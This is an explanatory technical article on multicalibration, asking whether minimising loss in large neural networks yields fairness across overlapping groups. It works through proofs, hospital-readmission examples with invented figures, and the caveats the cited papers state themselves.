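# Can fairness from loss minimisation be trusted, and what should practitioners check?

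## Calibration within groups, and the claim that it comes free with low loss

Multicalibration is a fairness property of models that predict probabilities, such as the chance that a patient will return to hospital, that a borrower will default or that a website should take down a post. A model is multicalibrated when its predictions match the observed frequency of an outcome across the whole population and within many groups of people at once, including groups that overlap. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta runs on hundreds of production models, at more than a million predictions a second.

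Most predictive models are trained to minimise average error over everyone, with no term for fairness. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* that minimising error can also produce multicalibration in large networks. But they wrote in the same paper that separate work on fairness is still needed, so a hospital's data team could not skip it just because their network has low error.

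### Predictors and losses

A predictor f takes the recorded features x of a case (age, diagnoses, earlier admissions) and returns f(x), the estimated probability that the outcome y will be 1 rather than 0. For the hospital, y = 1 means that the patient comes back within a month. A loss function measures how bad a prediction was once the outcome is known. Squared loss, for example, is (y − f(x))². If a patient with a score of 0.2 comes back, the loss is 0.64; if not, it is 0.04. Loss minimisation is the search for the predictor with the lowest average loss over the whole population.

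Squared loss is a proper loss, meaning that when an outcome has true probability p, a prediction of exactly p gives the lowest loss on average. For a prediction v, the average squared loss is p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v², which simplifies to (v − p)² + p(1 − p) and is lowest only at v = p. Cross-entropy, −y ln v − (1 − y) ln(1 − v), the usual loss for neural networks that classify, is also proper. Absolute error is not proper, because when the true probability is 0.3, a prediction of 0 gives the lowest average error. Training on it would therefore push the prediction below the true risk.

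The leftover term p(1 − p) is due to chance, and no predictor can remove it. The rest is excess loss, the amount by which a predictor's average loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. A team can measure its loss but not its excess loss, because nobody knows the true probabilities.

Training on a proper loss does not guarantee calibrated probabilities. For any single prediction, the true probability minimises the expected loss, but a model computes all its predictions from one shared formula. If the formula is too simple, improving one patient's score can worsen another's. Błasiok and colleagues give the example of logistic regression, where even the lowest-loss model may fail to match observed frequencies across the population. They credit this result to a companion paper, *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023).

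### A model that is right overall and wrong for both groups

A predictor is calibrated when, among the cases to which it gives probability p, a fraction p have the outcome. About 80% of patients with a score of 0.8 should return, for example. The hospital can check this on held-out data, meaning labelled cases that the team kept out of training to test or correct the model. The following example uses invented figures for 1,000 held-out patients in two groups, and the model gives only two scores to keep the arithmetic simple.

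| Score | Everyone | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100 of 500 return (20%) | 60 of 400 return (15%) | 40 of 100 return (40%) |
| 0.60 | 300 of 500 return (60%) | 220 of 400 return (55%) | 80 of 100 return (80%) |
| Both (average score 0.40) | 400 of 1,000 return (40%) | 280 of 800 return (35%) | 120 of 200 return (60%) |

The scores are five percentage points too high for group A and twenty points too low for group B. Because A is four times the size of B, these errors cancel out in the column for everyone. But they still affect patients. If the hospital offers follow-up care to everyone with a score above 0.3, it leaves out a hundred people in group B, even though 40% of them return.

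*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) cites 2019 work by Obermeyer and colleagues, which found that calibration error differed by race in systems that select high-risk patients for extra care. If a hospital intervenes above a threshold, such differences can lead to unequal access to treatment.

Calibration error is the average gap between score and observed rate, with each score weighted by its number of patients. In the table, it is 0 overall, 0.05 in group A and 0.20 in group B. The worst-group calibration error is the largest value among a stated list of groups, here 0.20. If a team lists only A and B, this measure can miss a larger error in a third group that includes patients from both.

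### The definition, symbol by symbol

Multicalibration replaces the short list with a whole class of groups. In the version that Błasiok and colleagues use, a predictor f is multicalibrated if every auditor function c in a chosen class satisfies

|E[c(x, f(x)) (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ

- y − f(x) is the prediction error with its sign, positive on average where scores are too low.
- c(x, f(x)) is the auditor function. It takes a case's features and its prediction and returns a value from −1 to 1. If it returns 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, it picks out that group; other values weight people more or less heavily.
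- E is the average over the whole population, members and non-members alike.
- The vertical bars drop the sign, so that scores that are too high count the same as scores that are too low.
- γ is the tolerance, a small positive number.

Let the auditor function c be 1 for group B and 0 for group A. The model predicts 80 returns in B and there are 120, a surplus of 40, which gives 0.04 when divided by all 1,000 patients. The auditor function for group A gives −0.04, and one that is 1 on B and −1 on A gives 0.08. With γ = 0.05, the model passes for each group separately but fails for the function that compares them.

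The 0.04 is much smaller than the twenty-point error within the group because E averages over everyone. The formula multiplies the group's error by the group's share of the population, here 0.20 times one fifth. To find the error that patients in the group experience, a team has to divide by that share.

The auditor function c should depend on the prediction as well as the features, because errors at different scores can cancel out. Consider the 200 patients over 75, some from each group. Suppose 35 of the 100 with a score of 0.20 return, and 45 of the 100 with a score of 0.60. That makes 80 returns, exactly the number the scores imply, so a function that depends only on age gives 0. But the low scores are fifteen points too low and the high scores fifteen points too high. Setting c to 1 for over-75s at 0.20, −1 for over-75s at 0.60, and 0 for everyone else exposes these errors, giving 0.03.

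Multiaccuracy is the weaker property in which auditor functions take the features as input but not the prediction. The model is multiaccurate for the over-75s but not multicalibrated for them. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a multiaccurate predictor can still be overconfident within a group, while even a light form of multicalibration prevents this. Multiaccuracy is easier to achieve, because a team can reach it by minimising squared loss over weighted sums of the auditor functions, and it takes fewer labelled cases than full multicalibration.

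Definitions vary a little between papers. The original definition allowed only auditor functions that multiply a function of the features by a function of the prediction, and Tax and colleagues use the same approach, combining a group with an interval of scores. The broader form above suits neural networks because a small network can take both x and f(x) as inputs. Plain calibration is the special case in which c depends only on the prediction.

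### Why the notion covers overlapping groups

Calibration was a test of fairness long before it was used in machine learning. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, trace it to 1960s research on educational testing, which compared how test scores related to later outcomes in different groups. Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, added the requirement that calibration hold for every group that a specified class of computations can identify, including many overlapping subgroups of a protected group.

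The abstract of *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017 preprint) distinguishes biased training data from biases that the analysis introduces, by accident or malice, and that the data do not support. The paper addresses the second problem. Multicalibration therefore measures a model against the recorded outcomes. If a hospital's records understate illness in some group, a multicalibrated model will understate it too.

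Checking calibration for one attribute at a time is not enough. Suppose 400 patients all have a score of 0.5, with 100 in each combination of sex and age band. 70 of the younger women return, as do 30 of the older women, 30 of the younger men and 70 of the older men. The return rate is exactly 50% for women, men, younger patients and older patients, but it differs from the score by 20 percentage points in all four combinations.

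In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) gave the example of a class of auditor functions that each combine up to four conditions, such as race, gender and two other features, so that the audit covers intersections as well as broad categories. They had reason to test intersections because an earlier study, Gender Shades, had found that three commercial face recognition systems were roughly 90% accurate overall at telling men from women, but with gaps of up to 34% between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Those figures measure accuracy, not calibration, but a good average can hide poor calibration at an intersection in the same way.

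A rich class of groups also guards against scores that hide differences within a group. Liu and colleagues note that a model that gives every member of a group the group's average rate is calibrated for that group. The hospital could therefore calibrate its scores for group B by giving all 200 patients 0.60, which would hide the difference between those who return 40% of the time and those who return 80% of the time. Gopalan and colleagues call this algorithmic stereotyping. An auditor function that picks out, say, the group-B patients with earlier admissions would detect it if their return rate differs from 60%.

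Kim and colleagues explain why no one can protect every conceivable group. Passing every possible test would require learning each case's outcome exactly, which a small sample cannot support. The guarantee therefore covers only identifiable groups, those whose membership some function in the auditor class can compute from the features, so the choice of class determines which groups are covered.

### The "for free" reading

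Hebert-Johnson and colleagues achieved multicalibration by post-processing, which corrects a trained model's predictions without retraining the model. Liu and colleagues were the first to carefully develop the idea that training alone might be enough. They proved that for squared loss, a predictor's average calibration gap across groups is at most four times the square root of its excess loss, and concluded that ordinary training often produces calibration by group.

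The bound holds, but it is useful only when excess loss is very small. An excess loss of 0.0001 guarantees a gap of at most 0.04, while an excess loss of 0.01 guarantees only 0.4, which is too loose to be much use. The standard of comparison is also strict, because excess loss is measured against the best possible predictor that knows each person's group as well as the features. If the features do not reveal the group and the group matters to the outcome, excess loss can stay high however long the model trains. Liu and colleagues also proved that low excess loss generally conflicts with two other fairness criteria, separation (scores unrelated to group among people with the same outcome) and independence (scores unrelated to group overall).

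Qualifications like these get lost as a result is cited and summarised. A blog post, *A Simplistic Guide to Using Fairness Criteria in Machine Learning* (2025), cites Liu and colleagues for the view that calibration is "basically 'free'" under mild technical conditions, one of which is that the available features are adequate. It suggests the calibration-based view of fairness as the default wherever more than one view is acceptable, partly because that problem is easier to solve well. The summary of Liu and colleagues is fair except for the word "mild". Whether the features are adequate for a given group is an empirical question, and for some groups the claim that calibration is free depends entirely on the answer.

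The 2023 theorem drops the requirement that the model come close to the true probabilities. For all but a limited number of network sizes, a network with nearly the lowest squared loss possible at its size is multicalibrated for the groups that a sufficiently smaller network can identify. This could make the hospital's team more tempted to stop checking calibration within groups once the loss is low.

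Błasiok and colleagues caution in their introduction that their result concerns what networks can represent, and that it does not apply to any specific training algorithm or settle how much data a team needs. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) similarly calls the result non-constructive, because it assumes a way to find the lowest-loss network without providing one.

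The second warning closes the paper, under the heading "Risks". There they predict that readers will conclude that "fairness/multicalibration comes for free if you just optimize loss in DNNs" (deep neural networks). They reject this conclusion, arguing that multicalibration is only one notion of fairness, that it cannot protect groups the features do not identify (which may include racial groups), and that its protection weakens as groups get smaller. They add that a practitioner with an explicit list of groups to protect should consider every step of building the model, not only optimisation.

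They think a manager who worries about multicalibration and tells the team simply to minimise loss is pushing to some extent in the right direction. But for a team with particular groups to protect, they also suggest changing the architecture, collecting more data and adding features. They recommend measuring multicalibration directly too, since this may reveal groups that are hard to calibrate well with the current model and data.

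## Why a miscalibrated group means the loss can still be lowered

If a group's scores are too low, raising them lowers the average loss for the whole population. This fact connects ordinary training with multicalibration. Its proof takes a few lines of algebra and shows how much the loss falls.

### The loss-reduction lemma

Take a predictor f and an auditor function c, writing f for f(x) and c for c(x, f(x)). Let β be the quantity that the definition of multicalibration limits, with its sign kept:

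β = E[c(y − f)]

Replacing f by f + βc, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, lowers the squared loss by at least β². Błasiok and colleagues note that essentially all earlier algorithms that reach multicalibration by repeated corrections rely on this lemma.

To prove it, write L(f) for the average squared loss, E[(y − f)²]. The new prediction error is y − f − βc, and expanding its square gives

L(f + βc) = L(f) − 2β E[c(y − f)] + β² E[c²]

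By definition, E[c(y − f)] is β, so the middle term is −2β². And since c lies between −1 and 1, its square is at most 1, so the last term is at most β². Therefore

L(f + βc) ≤ L(f) − 2β² + β² = L(f) − β²

The sum f + βc can fall outside the range of a probability, such as 1.03. Clipping moves it to 1, which is closer to both possible outcomes, 0 and 1, so clipping never raises the loss.

Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population, and the model gives all its members a score of 0.3 although 40% of them have the outcome. With c equal to 1 on the group and 0 elsewhere, β is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the lemma guarantees that the loss falls by at least 0.0004. The correction raises the group's scores from 0.30 to 0.32, which lowers the loss by 0.00072. Raising them by the full 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.002.

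The lemma's step is too small here because β is an average over everyone. If we replace β with a step of size t, the loss changes by −2tβ + t²E[c²]. The loss is lowest at t = β/E[c²], which in the example is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. When all the scores in a group are off by the same amount, the best correction lowers the loss by the group's share of the population times the square of the error.

Because of that square, the average loss is a poor guide to errors within groups. The hospital model from the previous section has a squared loss of 0.200. Raising group B's scores by twenty points would reduce the loss by 0.008, and lowering group A's by five points would reduce it by another 0.002, to 0.190. So a model that badly underestimates the risk of a fifth of its patients has a loss only about 5% higher than the corrected version's. A team that compares models by their loss could easily overlook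 this.

The gain can be larger in practice. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* corrected trained models on six prediction tasks, using the models' scores and people's group membership. Squared loss on test data fell in all six. It fell from 0.183 to 0.143 for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, but only from 0.0302 to 0.0298 for commuting time, where the original model was already close to multicalibrated. Some of the gain may come from new information. For skin lesions, for example, the groups came from patient details such as age and sex, which an image model has to infer from the picture.

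Błasiok and colleagues point out that even a team rewarded only for lowering loss has a reason to look for miscalibrated groups, because correcting the predictions for such a group lowers the loss.

### When the model cannot make the correction

The lemma shows that a better predictor exists, but ordinary training may not find it. Training searches a fixed family of predictors, such as all logistic regressions on a given set of features. The corrected predictor f + βc may lie outside that family, in which case f can have the lowest loss in the family and still be miscalibrated.

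*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* gives an example with a single feature x and an outcome y. Half the cases have y = 0, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1. The other half have y = 1, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. Every case with x below −1 therefore has y = 0, and every case with x above 1 has y = 1. Between −1 and 1 the two outcomes are equally common, so the true probability that y = 1 is 0.5 throughout that range.

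Logistic regression predicts 1/(1 + e^−(wx + b)), an S-shaped curve, and training can only choose w and b. Here cross-entropy is lowest at b = 0 and w of about 1.45, which gives these predictions:

| x | True probability | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |

Each value of x has its own score, so the cases with a score of 0.79 are exactly those at x = 0.9, and only half of them have the outcome. Over all cases, the calibration error is about 0.12. More data would not reduce this error, because w and b already have their best values for the whole population.

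The family contains a perfectly calibrated predictor with w and b both 0, which predicts 0.5 for everyone when half of all cases have the outcome. But its cross-entropy is 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the fitted curve, so minimising the loss selects the fitted curve even though it is miscalibrated. Predicting the true probabilities would lower the loss to 0.35, but they form three flat steps, which no choice of w and b can produce.

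The example contradicts the common belief that logistic regression returns well-calibrated predictions by default because it optimises this loss directly. The same paper quotes this claim from the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library.

Logistic regression does guarantee a weaker property, multiaccuracy, with the features as auditor functions. Training can add any multiple of a feature to wx + b, so when the loss is at its lowest, no such addition can reduce it further, and the prediction errors weighted by any feature must average zero. If the hospital includes a yes-or-no feature for group B and doesn't penalise large weights, the group's average score will match its return rate on the training data. The scores can still be too high for some members of the group and too low for others.

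A decision tree sorts cases into leaves and gives each leaf one score, so changing the scores produces another tree of the same size. The tree of a given size with the lowest loss on a population must therefore be calibrated overall on that population. More generally, whether training yields calibration depends on whether the corrected model still belongs to the family of models being searched.

### Measuring against the best possible loss

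The family would not matter if the model were already close to the best possible predictor. The lemma's correction lowers the loss by β², and no correction can lower it below the best possible value. So for every auditor function, β² is at most the excess loss, and |β| is at most the square root of the excess loss.

The bound from Liu and colleagues in the previous section has the same form, but with a factor of 4 in front of the square root because it also covers how much group membership helps predict the outcome once the score is known. For the calibration gap alone, their proof gives a factor of 1, so an excess loss of 0.01 limits the average gap to 0.1 rather than 0.4.

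That figure is an average over all groups. For a single group, we divide the excess loss by the group's share of the population before taking the square root. With an excess loss of 0.01, a group that makes up 20% of patients could have a gap of up to 0.22, which is about the size of the error in the hospital's group B.

Because the guarantee depends on the square root of the excess loss, halving the permitted gap means cutting the excess loss to a quarter. Liu and colleagues proved that no better general rule is possible. In their example, the features are points on a circle, the true probability is a linear function of position, and the groups are the two sides of a line through the centre. With n training cases, ordinary least squares reduces the excess loss to the order of 1/n. But any method that learns a linear score has a fixed chance, whatever the size of n, of leaving a calibration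 gap of at least the order of 1/√n. The square root is therefore unavoidable even when the features reveal the group and the model family includes the true probability function.

This lower bound describes the worst case. Many models with a high excess loss are well calibrated, including one that predicts the group's average rate for every member of each group. A high excess loss therefore removes the guarantee but doesn't show that anything is wrong.

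The greater difficulty is that a team cannot calculate its excess loss from its measured loss alone. Suppose a model gives every patient a score of 0.5 and half of them return, so the measured squared loss is 0.25. If each patient really has an even chance of returning, the excess loss is 0. But if half are certain to return and the other half certain not to, and a better model could identify which from their records, the excess loss is 0.25. The team could distinguish these cases by observing many patients with identical records, but detailed records are seldom identical.

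For squared loss, Liu and colleagues divide excess loss into three parts:

- the distance between the trained model and the best model in its family, which more training data reduces;
- the distance between that best model and the best possible use of the features, which a richer family reduces;
- the loss that remains because the features do not reveal everything about group membership that matters to the outcome.

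A team can work on the first two and still have no idea how large the last one is.

### When no simple adjustment lowers the loss

The lemma compares f only with adjusted versions of itself, so f can be well calibrated even when it is far from the best possible predictor. If none of these adjustments lowers the loss by more than a small amount, a condition called local optimality, then every β must be small.

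A predictor is perfectly calibrated when each score equals the observed rate of the outcome among cases with that score. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* proves that, for losses such as squared loss and cross-entropy, this holds if and only if no adjustment based only on the score lowers the average loss. For example, if 60% of the cases with a score of 0.7 have the outcome, changing that score to 0.6 lowers the loss.

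Unlike excess loss, this quantity can be estimated. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, divide a model's loss into the part that the best adjustment of its scores would remove and the part that would remain. For squared loss, the removable part is the average squared gap between score and observed rate. A team can estimate it by fitting an adjustment on held-out data and measuring how far the loss falls. The remaining part combines chance with real differences between people who have the same score, and separating them is as hard as finding the excess loss.

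Neural networks cannot easily make arbitrary adjustments, such as raising a score of 0.700 while lowering one of 0.701. The paper on proper losses therefore also proves a version for gentle adjustments, which change a score v to v + η(v), where η never changes faster than v itself. The post-processing gap is the largest fall in squared loss that such an adjustment can achieve. The matching measure of calibration, called smooth calibration error, is the largest value of E[η(f)(y − f)] over functions η of this kind with values from −1 to 1. The two are related by

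(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

The left-hand inequality is the loss-reduction lemma with η(f) as the auditor function. If no gentle adjustment lowers the loss by more than 0.0004, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.02. The right-hand inequality gives the converse, that gentle adjustments can only slightly lower the loss of a nearly calibrated model.

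These results do not protect groups if the adjustments depend only on the score. The hospital's model is perfectly calibrated overall, so no function of its scores can lower its loss of 0.200, but an adjustment that also depends on the patient's group lowers it to 0.190. An appendix to the paper extends the result to multicalibration by allowing adjustments that also use the features. For cross-entropy, the adjustments apply to the log-odds, ln(f/(1 − f)), which a network usually computes just before its final probability. If no adjustment of limited size along any auditor function in a class lowers the cross-entropy by more than 0.0008, the model is multicalibrated for that class with a tolerance of 0.02. A claim that a model is locally optimal is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which adjustments it covers.

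The researchers who corrected models on six tasks used a version of this condition for groups, called loss saturation. They ran their correction a second time to see whether the loss would fall further. It fell by at most 0.0001, and on some tasks it rose slightly. This is good evidence that no improvement remained, but not proof, since an algorithm can fail to find an improvement that exists.

Well-trained networks should come close to local optimality. A few extra layers can make a gentle adjustment, so if such an adjustment would noticeably lower the loss, further training or a slightly deeper network should produce it. The paper on proper losses presents this as a plausible explanation and acknowledges that it has no complete proof for networks trained in the usual way.

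Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, apply the same reasoning to language models. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where it gives one answer a 70% probability. Reducing that probability on all such questions would lower its loss. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when it is locally optimal, meaning that no adjustment in a matching set would lower its loss. But they assume, with only partial theoretical support, that training on large amounts of text picks up every improvement that is easy to learn. They also note that local optimality has to hold separately on each set of questions used for evaluation. Otherwise, overconfidence in mathematics could cancel underconfidence in trivia, much as the errors for groups A and B cancel in the hospital's model.

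### Why the loss must be measured on new cases

The loss discussed so far is the average over the population, which a team estimates with test data not used in training. Training loss can be a misleading substitute. Suppose the hospital's network memorises its training set, giving a score of 1 to every patient who returned and 0 to everyone else. Its training loss is 0, no adjustment can lower it, and the model is perfectly calibrated on the training data for every possible group. Now suppose that only 70% of new patients with a score of 1 return. Changing their scores to 0.7 would cut their average squared loss from 0.30 to 0.21, so the model is far from locally optimal on new patients.

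This may explain why some generations of neural networks were better calibrated than others. According to the paper on proper losses, earlier image classifiers fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so a low training loss was weak evidence of a low test loss. Newer models train on so much data that the two losses are nearly equal. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025) shows that smooth calibration error on new data is at most its value on the training data plus a term for the difference between training and new data. For the network that memorises its patients, the training value is zero, so the whole error comes from the second term.

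A hospital's model is more likely to resemble the older image classifiers. Berta and colleagues report that miscalibration remains widespread when training repeats over the same data many times, which is standard for tables of records and for adapting a large pretrained model to a specific task. Models that were well calibrated after pretraining tend to become miscalibrated during this adaptation.

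Many teams guard against overfitting by checking the loss on held-out data after each training pass and keeping the version with the lowest loss. This helps, but it does not ensure calibration. When Berta and colleagues tracked an image classifier during training, its calibration error and the rest of its loss were lowest at different times, and the version with the lowest total loss still had some calibration error. This method compares a model only with other versions from the same training run. To find out whether the chosen version is locally optimal, the team has to adjust that version's predictions, by group as well as by score, and see whether the loss on new cases falls.

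## The theorem for large neural networks, premise by premise

Logistic regression can be miscalibrated even at its lowest loss, because the corrected predictor f + βc is usually not a logistic regression. For a neural network, the corrected predictor is a slightly larger neural network. The 2023 theorem combines this fact with a count of how often a slightly larger network can have a much lower loss.

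### What the theorem guarantees

Błasiok and colleagues measure the size of a network by its number of nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of the features and the outputs of earlier nodes, adds a constant, and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. The network that makes the predictions has size n, and the networks that serve as auditor functions have size k. L(f) is the average squared loss of f over the population, and OPT_n is the lowest loss that networks of size n can reach.

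The main result, Theorem 1.2, holds for every population, every k and every α > 0. For all but at most (k + 2)/α sizes n, and for every ε between 0 and 1,

L(f) ≤ OPT_n + ε implies |E[c(x, f(x)) (y − f(x))]| ≤ √(α + ε)

for every n-node network f and every auditor function c that a k-node network can compute. In words, a network within ε of the lowest loss for its size is multicalibrated with tolerance √(α + ε), unless its size is one of a limited number of exceptions. We can choose α freely, but a smaller α, which tightens the tolerance, also allows more exceptions.

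Even a small k covers many groups in a table of records. If the hospital records age in whole years, two nodes can pick out the over-75s. The first computes max(0, age − 76). The second subtracts that from age − 75 and replaces negative results with 0, so it outputs 1 for anyone aged 76 or more and 0 for everyone else. A third node can restrict the group to people with an earlier admission. The prediction is also an input, so a few more nodes can restrict the group to people whose scores fall in a given range. Picking out a group in photographs may take a far larger network.

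Earlier guarantees, such as the bound from Liu and colleagues, needed a loss close to that of the best possible predictor. In this theorem, ε measures a network's loss only against that of other networks of the same size. Suppose the best network with n nodes has a loss of 0.19, while predicting the true probabilities would give 0.12. The excess loss is 0.07, so the older argument guarantees only that |β| is at most √0.07, or about 0.26. The theorem can still give a bound of 0.05 if n is not exceptional.

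Earlier work gave some reason to doubt that such a result was possible. It had shown that a multicalibrated predictor is an "omnipredictor", meaning a team can use it to do nearly as well as a set of benchmark models on any loss in a broad class. Błasiok and colleagues thought it tempting to conclude that minimising one particular loss could not produce a predictor that works for so many others.

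### The proof in four steps

1. Suppose an n-node network f has an average error β against some k-node auditor function c. By the loss-reduction lemma, the corrected predictor h = clip(f + βc) has a loss of at most L(f) − β².
2. The corrected predictor is a network with n + k + 2 nodes. It needs n nodes for f, k for c, and two more to keep the result between 0 and 1. Its loss cannot be below OPT_{n+k+2}, so β² ≤ L(f) − OPT_{n+k+2}.
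3. Call a size n exceptional if k + 2 extra nodes would lower the best loss by more than α. At any other size, a network within ε of OPT_n is within α + ε of OPT_{n+k+2}. Step 2 then gives β² ≤ α + ε, which is the guarantee.
4. The best loss starts at no more than 1, never goes below 0 and never rises with size, because a larger network can leave its extra nodes idle. Go through the sizes in steps of k + 2, such as 0, k + 2, 2(k + 2) and so on. Each exceptional size in this sequence is followed by a fall of more than α before the next size. These falls do not overlap and add up to at most 1, so the sequence contains at most 1/α exceptional sizes. There are k + 2 such sequences, one for each starting point from 0 to k + 1, which gives (k + 2)/α in total.

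The proof relies on few properties of neural networks. Theorem 1.3 extends it to any sequence of growing model families in which correcting a predictor moves it only k places up the sequence. The result then fails for at most k/α families in the sequence. Błasiok and colleagues note that decision trees can incorporate corrections too, but nobody has an algorithm that provably finds the tree with the lowest squared loss.

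### What the guarantee amounts to in numbers

Suppose the hospital wants a tolerance of 0.05 for all groups that a 1,000-node network can compute. If training reaches the lowest possible loss, so that ε = 0, then α must be 0.05² = 0.0025. There are then at most 1,002/0.0025 = 400,800 exceptional sizes. If training instead ends 0.0025 above the lowest loss, the tolerance for the same α rises to √0.005, or about 0.07.

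| Auditor size k | Distance from lowest loss ε | α | Tolerance γ | Exceptional sizes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 400,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.07 | 400,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.05 | 801,600 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10,020,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 4,800 |

A tolerance of 0.05 requires ε to be below 0.0025 whatever the size of the network, because α must be positive. A tolerance of 0.01 requires a loss within 0.0001 of the lowest.

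The bound of 400,800 exceptions is higher than it needs to be because it allows for the best loss to fall from 1 to 0. In the hospital, where 40% of patients return, a single node can predict 0.40 for everyone, which gives a squared loss of 0.24. From that size on, the best loss can fall by a total of at most 0.24, so the bound drops to about 96,000.

That is still a large number for a hospital. A network with three layers of 256 nodes each has 768 nodes, and every size up to 768 could be exceptional. In the paper's general design, each node can take input from every earlier node, so a network with 400,800 nodes can have about 80 billion weights. For ordinary tables of records, the theorem is more informative about simple groups, with k around 10, than about all the groups a 1,000-node network could identify.

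### Avoiding the exceptional sizes

The theorem limits the number of exceptional sizes but doesn't show which sizes they are. Błasiok and colleagues argue that the choice of n usually involves enough randomness to make an exceptional size unlikely. If a team picked n at random from 40 million sizes, the chance of picking one of 400,800 exceptions would be about 1%. They compare this to smoothed analysis, a way of studying algorithms that assumes some randomness in the problems that arise in practice.

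The argument is reasonable for very large networks, because adding 1,002 nodes to a network with tens of millions would seldom lower its best loss by 0.0025. It doesn't help a team choosing among sizes up to 10,000 nodes, since all of those sizes could be exceptional.

A penalty on size removes the exceptions altogether. Instead of fixing n, the team searches over all sizes for the network that minimises

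L(f) + αn/(k + 2)

and the result is multicalibrated with tolerance √(α + ε), where ε is now the distance from the lowest penalised loss. Adding k + 2 nodes raises the penalty by exactly α. If those nodes could lower the loss by more than α + ε, the search would have preferred the larger network, so step 3 of the proof always applies. With k = 1,000 and α = 0.0025, each node has to lower the loss by about 0.0000025 to justify its place. The chosen network need never have more than 400,800 nodes, because beyond that the penalty alone would exceed 1. Błasiok and colleagues give an economic reason for such a penalty, which is that larger models cost more to run.

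Teams more often penalise large weights than the number of nodes. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) gives a guarantee for that kind of penalty, but smooth calibration error is measured across the whole population, not within each group.

A team can also use the proof to check a network without knowing which sizes are exceptional. By step 2, β² is at most the amount by which a network with k + 2 more nodes could improve on f. If the team trains a somewhat larger network and its loss on new cases is 0.01 lower, the proof cannot establish a tolerance below 0.1 for the original network. Finding no improvement is weaker evidence, since the larger network may have trained badly.

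### Why the count cannot be much smaller

Błasiok and colleagues could not show that neural networks have as many exceptional sizes as the bound allows, but they showed it for a simpler family, in which a predictor of size n can combine any n of the available yes-or-no features in any way. A correction that uses k features turns such a predictor into one that uses at most n + k features, so the same proof applies, with at most k/α exceptions. Theorem 1.4 states this for multiaccuracy, the weaker property in which auditor functions do not use the prediction.

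An example with three features shows how the guarantee fails. Each feature is independently yes or no with equal probability, and y = 1 when at least two are yes. Any predictor that uses only the first two features has the same average prediction whether the third is yes or no. But y = 1 in 75% of cases when the third feature is yes and in only 25% when it is no, so the average prediction is off by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of the two groups. This is true even of the lowest-loss predictor of size 2.

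The general proof uses many features and lets y follow the majority. Any predictor that leaves out k of them is wrong, on average, about the group in which most of the omitted features are yes. For k = 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.05, the construction has 40,487 features, and every predictor that uses 39,488 or fewer fails. That number is about a tenth of the 400,000 exceptions that the upper bound allows, so the bound has the right order of magnitude for this family. A much better result for neural networks would have to use some property they have besides the ability to absorb corrections.

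In this example the exceptional sizes are all the smallest ones. This matters for the argument that n is effectively random, because a team that can afford only small models would always choose an exceptional size.

### Training may not reach the lowest loss

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The theorem doesn't show that this process reaches a loss within ε of OPT_n, and a team cannot measure the gap because nobody knows OPT_n. Błasiok and colleagues call their model "highly unrealistic" because it assumes unlimited data and computing power, but they defend it as a result about what networks can represent. At most sizes, some network is both multicalibrated and as accurate as any other of its size, whereas simpler models may have to give up one for the other.

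The theorem can also be used in reverse, to infer from a miscalibrated group that training has not minimised the loss. The hospital's model has a squared loss of 0.200, and correcting both groups lowers it to 0.190. Suppose the model is a network whose size is not exceptional for α = 0.0025, and k nodes are enough to make the correction. The corrected network has k + 2 more nodes, which can account for at most 0.0025 of the improvement. Networks of the original size can therefore reach a loss of about 0.1925, so training has stopped at least 0.0075 above the minimum for that size.

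The companion paper, *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, argues that continued training should pick up simple adjustments that lower the loss. Its second argument rests on a conjecture that gradient descent behaves as if it were minimising the loss plus a penalty on complexity. The paper proves that minimising this sum gives overall calibration if the family contains the adjusted predictors and the adjustments add little to the penalty.

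Neither argument is a proof for trained networks. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that language models learn every easy improvement, and they cite the 2023 theorem as partial justification because it shows that slightly larger networks can represent these improvements. The theorem does not show that training finds them, so researchers have to test that by measuring trained models.

### The data are not unlimited

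The theorem concerns the loss over the whole population, but a team only ever has a sample. Błasiok and colleagues give two replies to this objection. The first is that with enough cases relative to the number of weights, the training loss of every n-node network is close to its population loss, so the network with the lowest training loss is nearly optimal on the population too. They consider this reply unsatisfactory themselves, because the known bounds on the difference between the two losses are too loose to describe how real networks perform. Such bounds would be useless to a hospital training a network with billions of weights on a few thousand patients.

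Their second reply is that some models train on so much data that they use each example only once. Every example is then new to the model, so gradient descent works directly on the population loss. In 2023 they could add that most large language models were trained this way.

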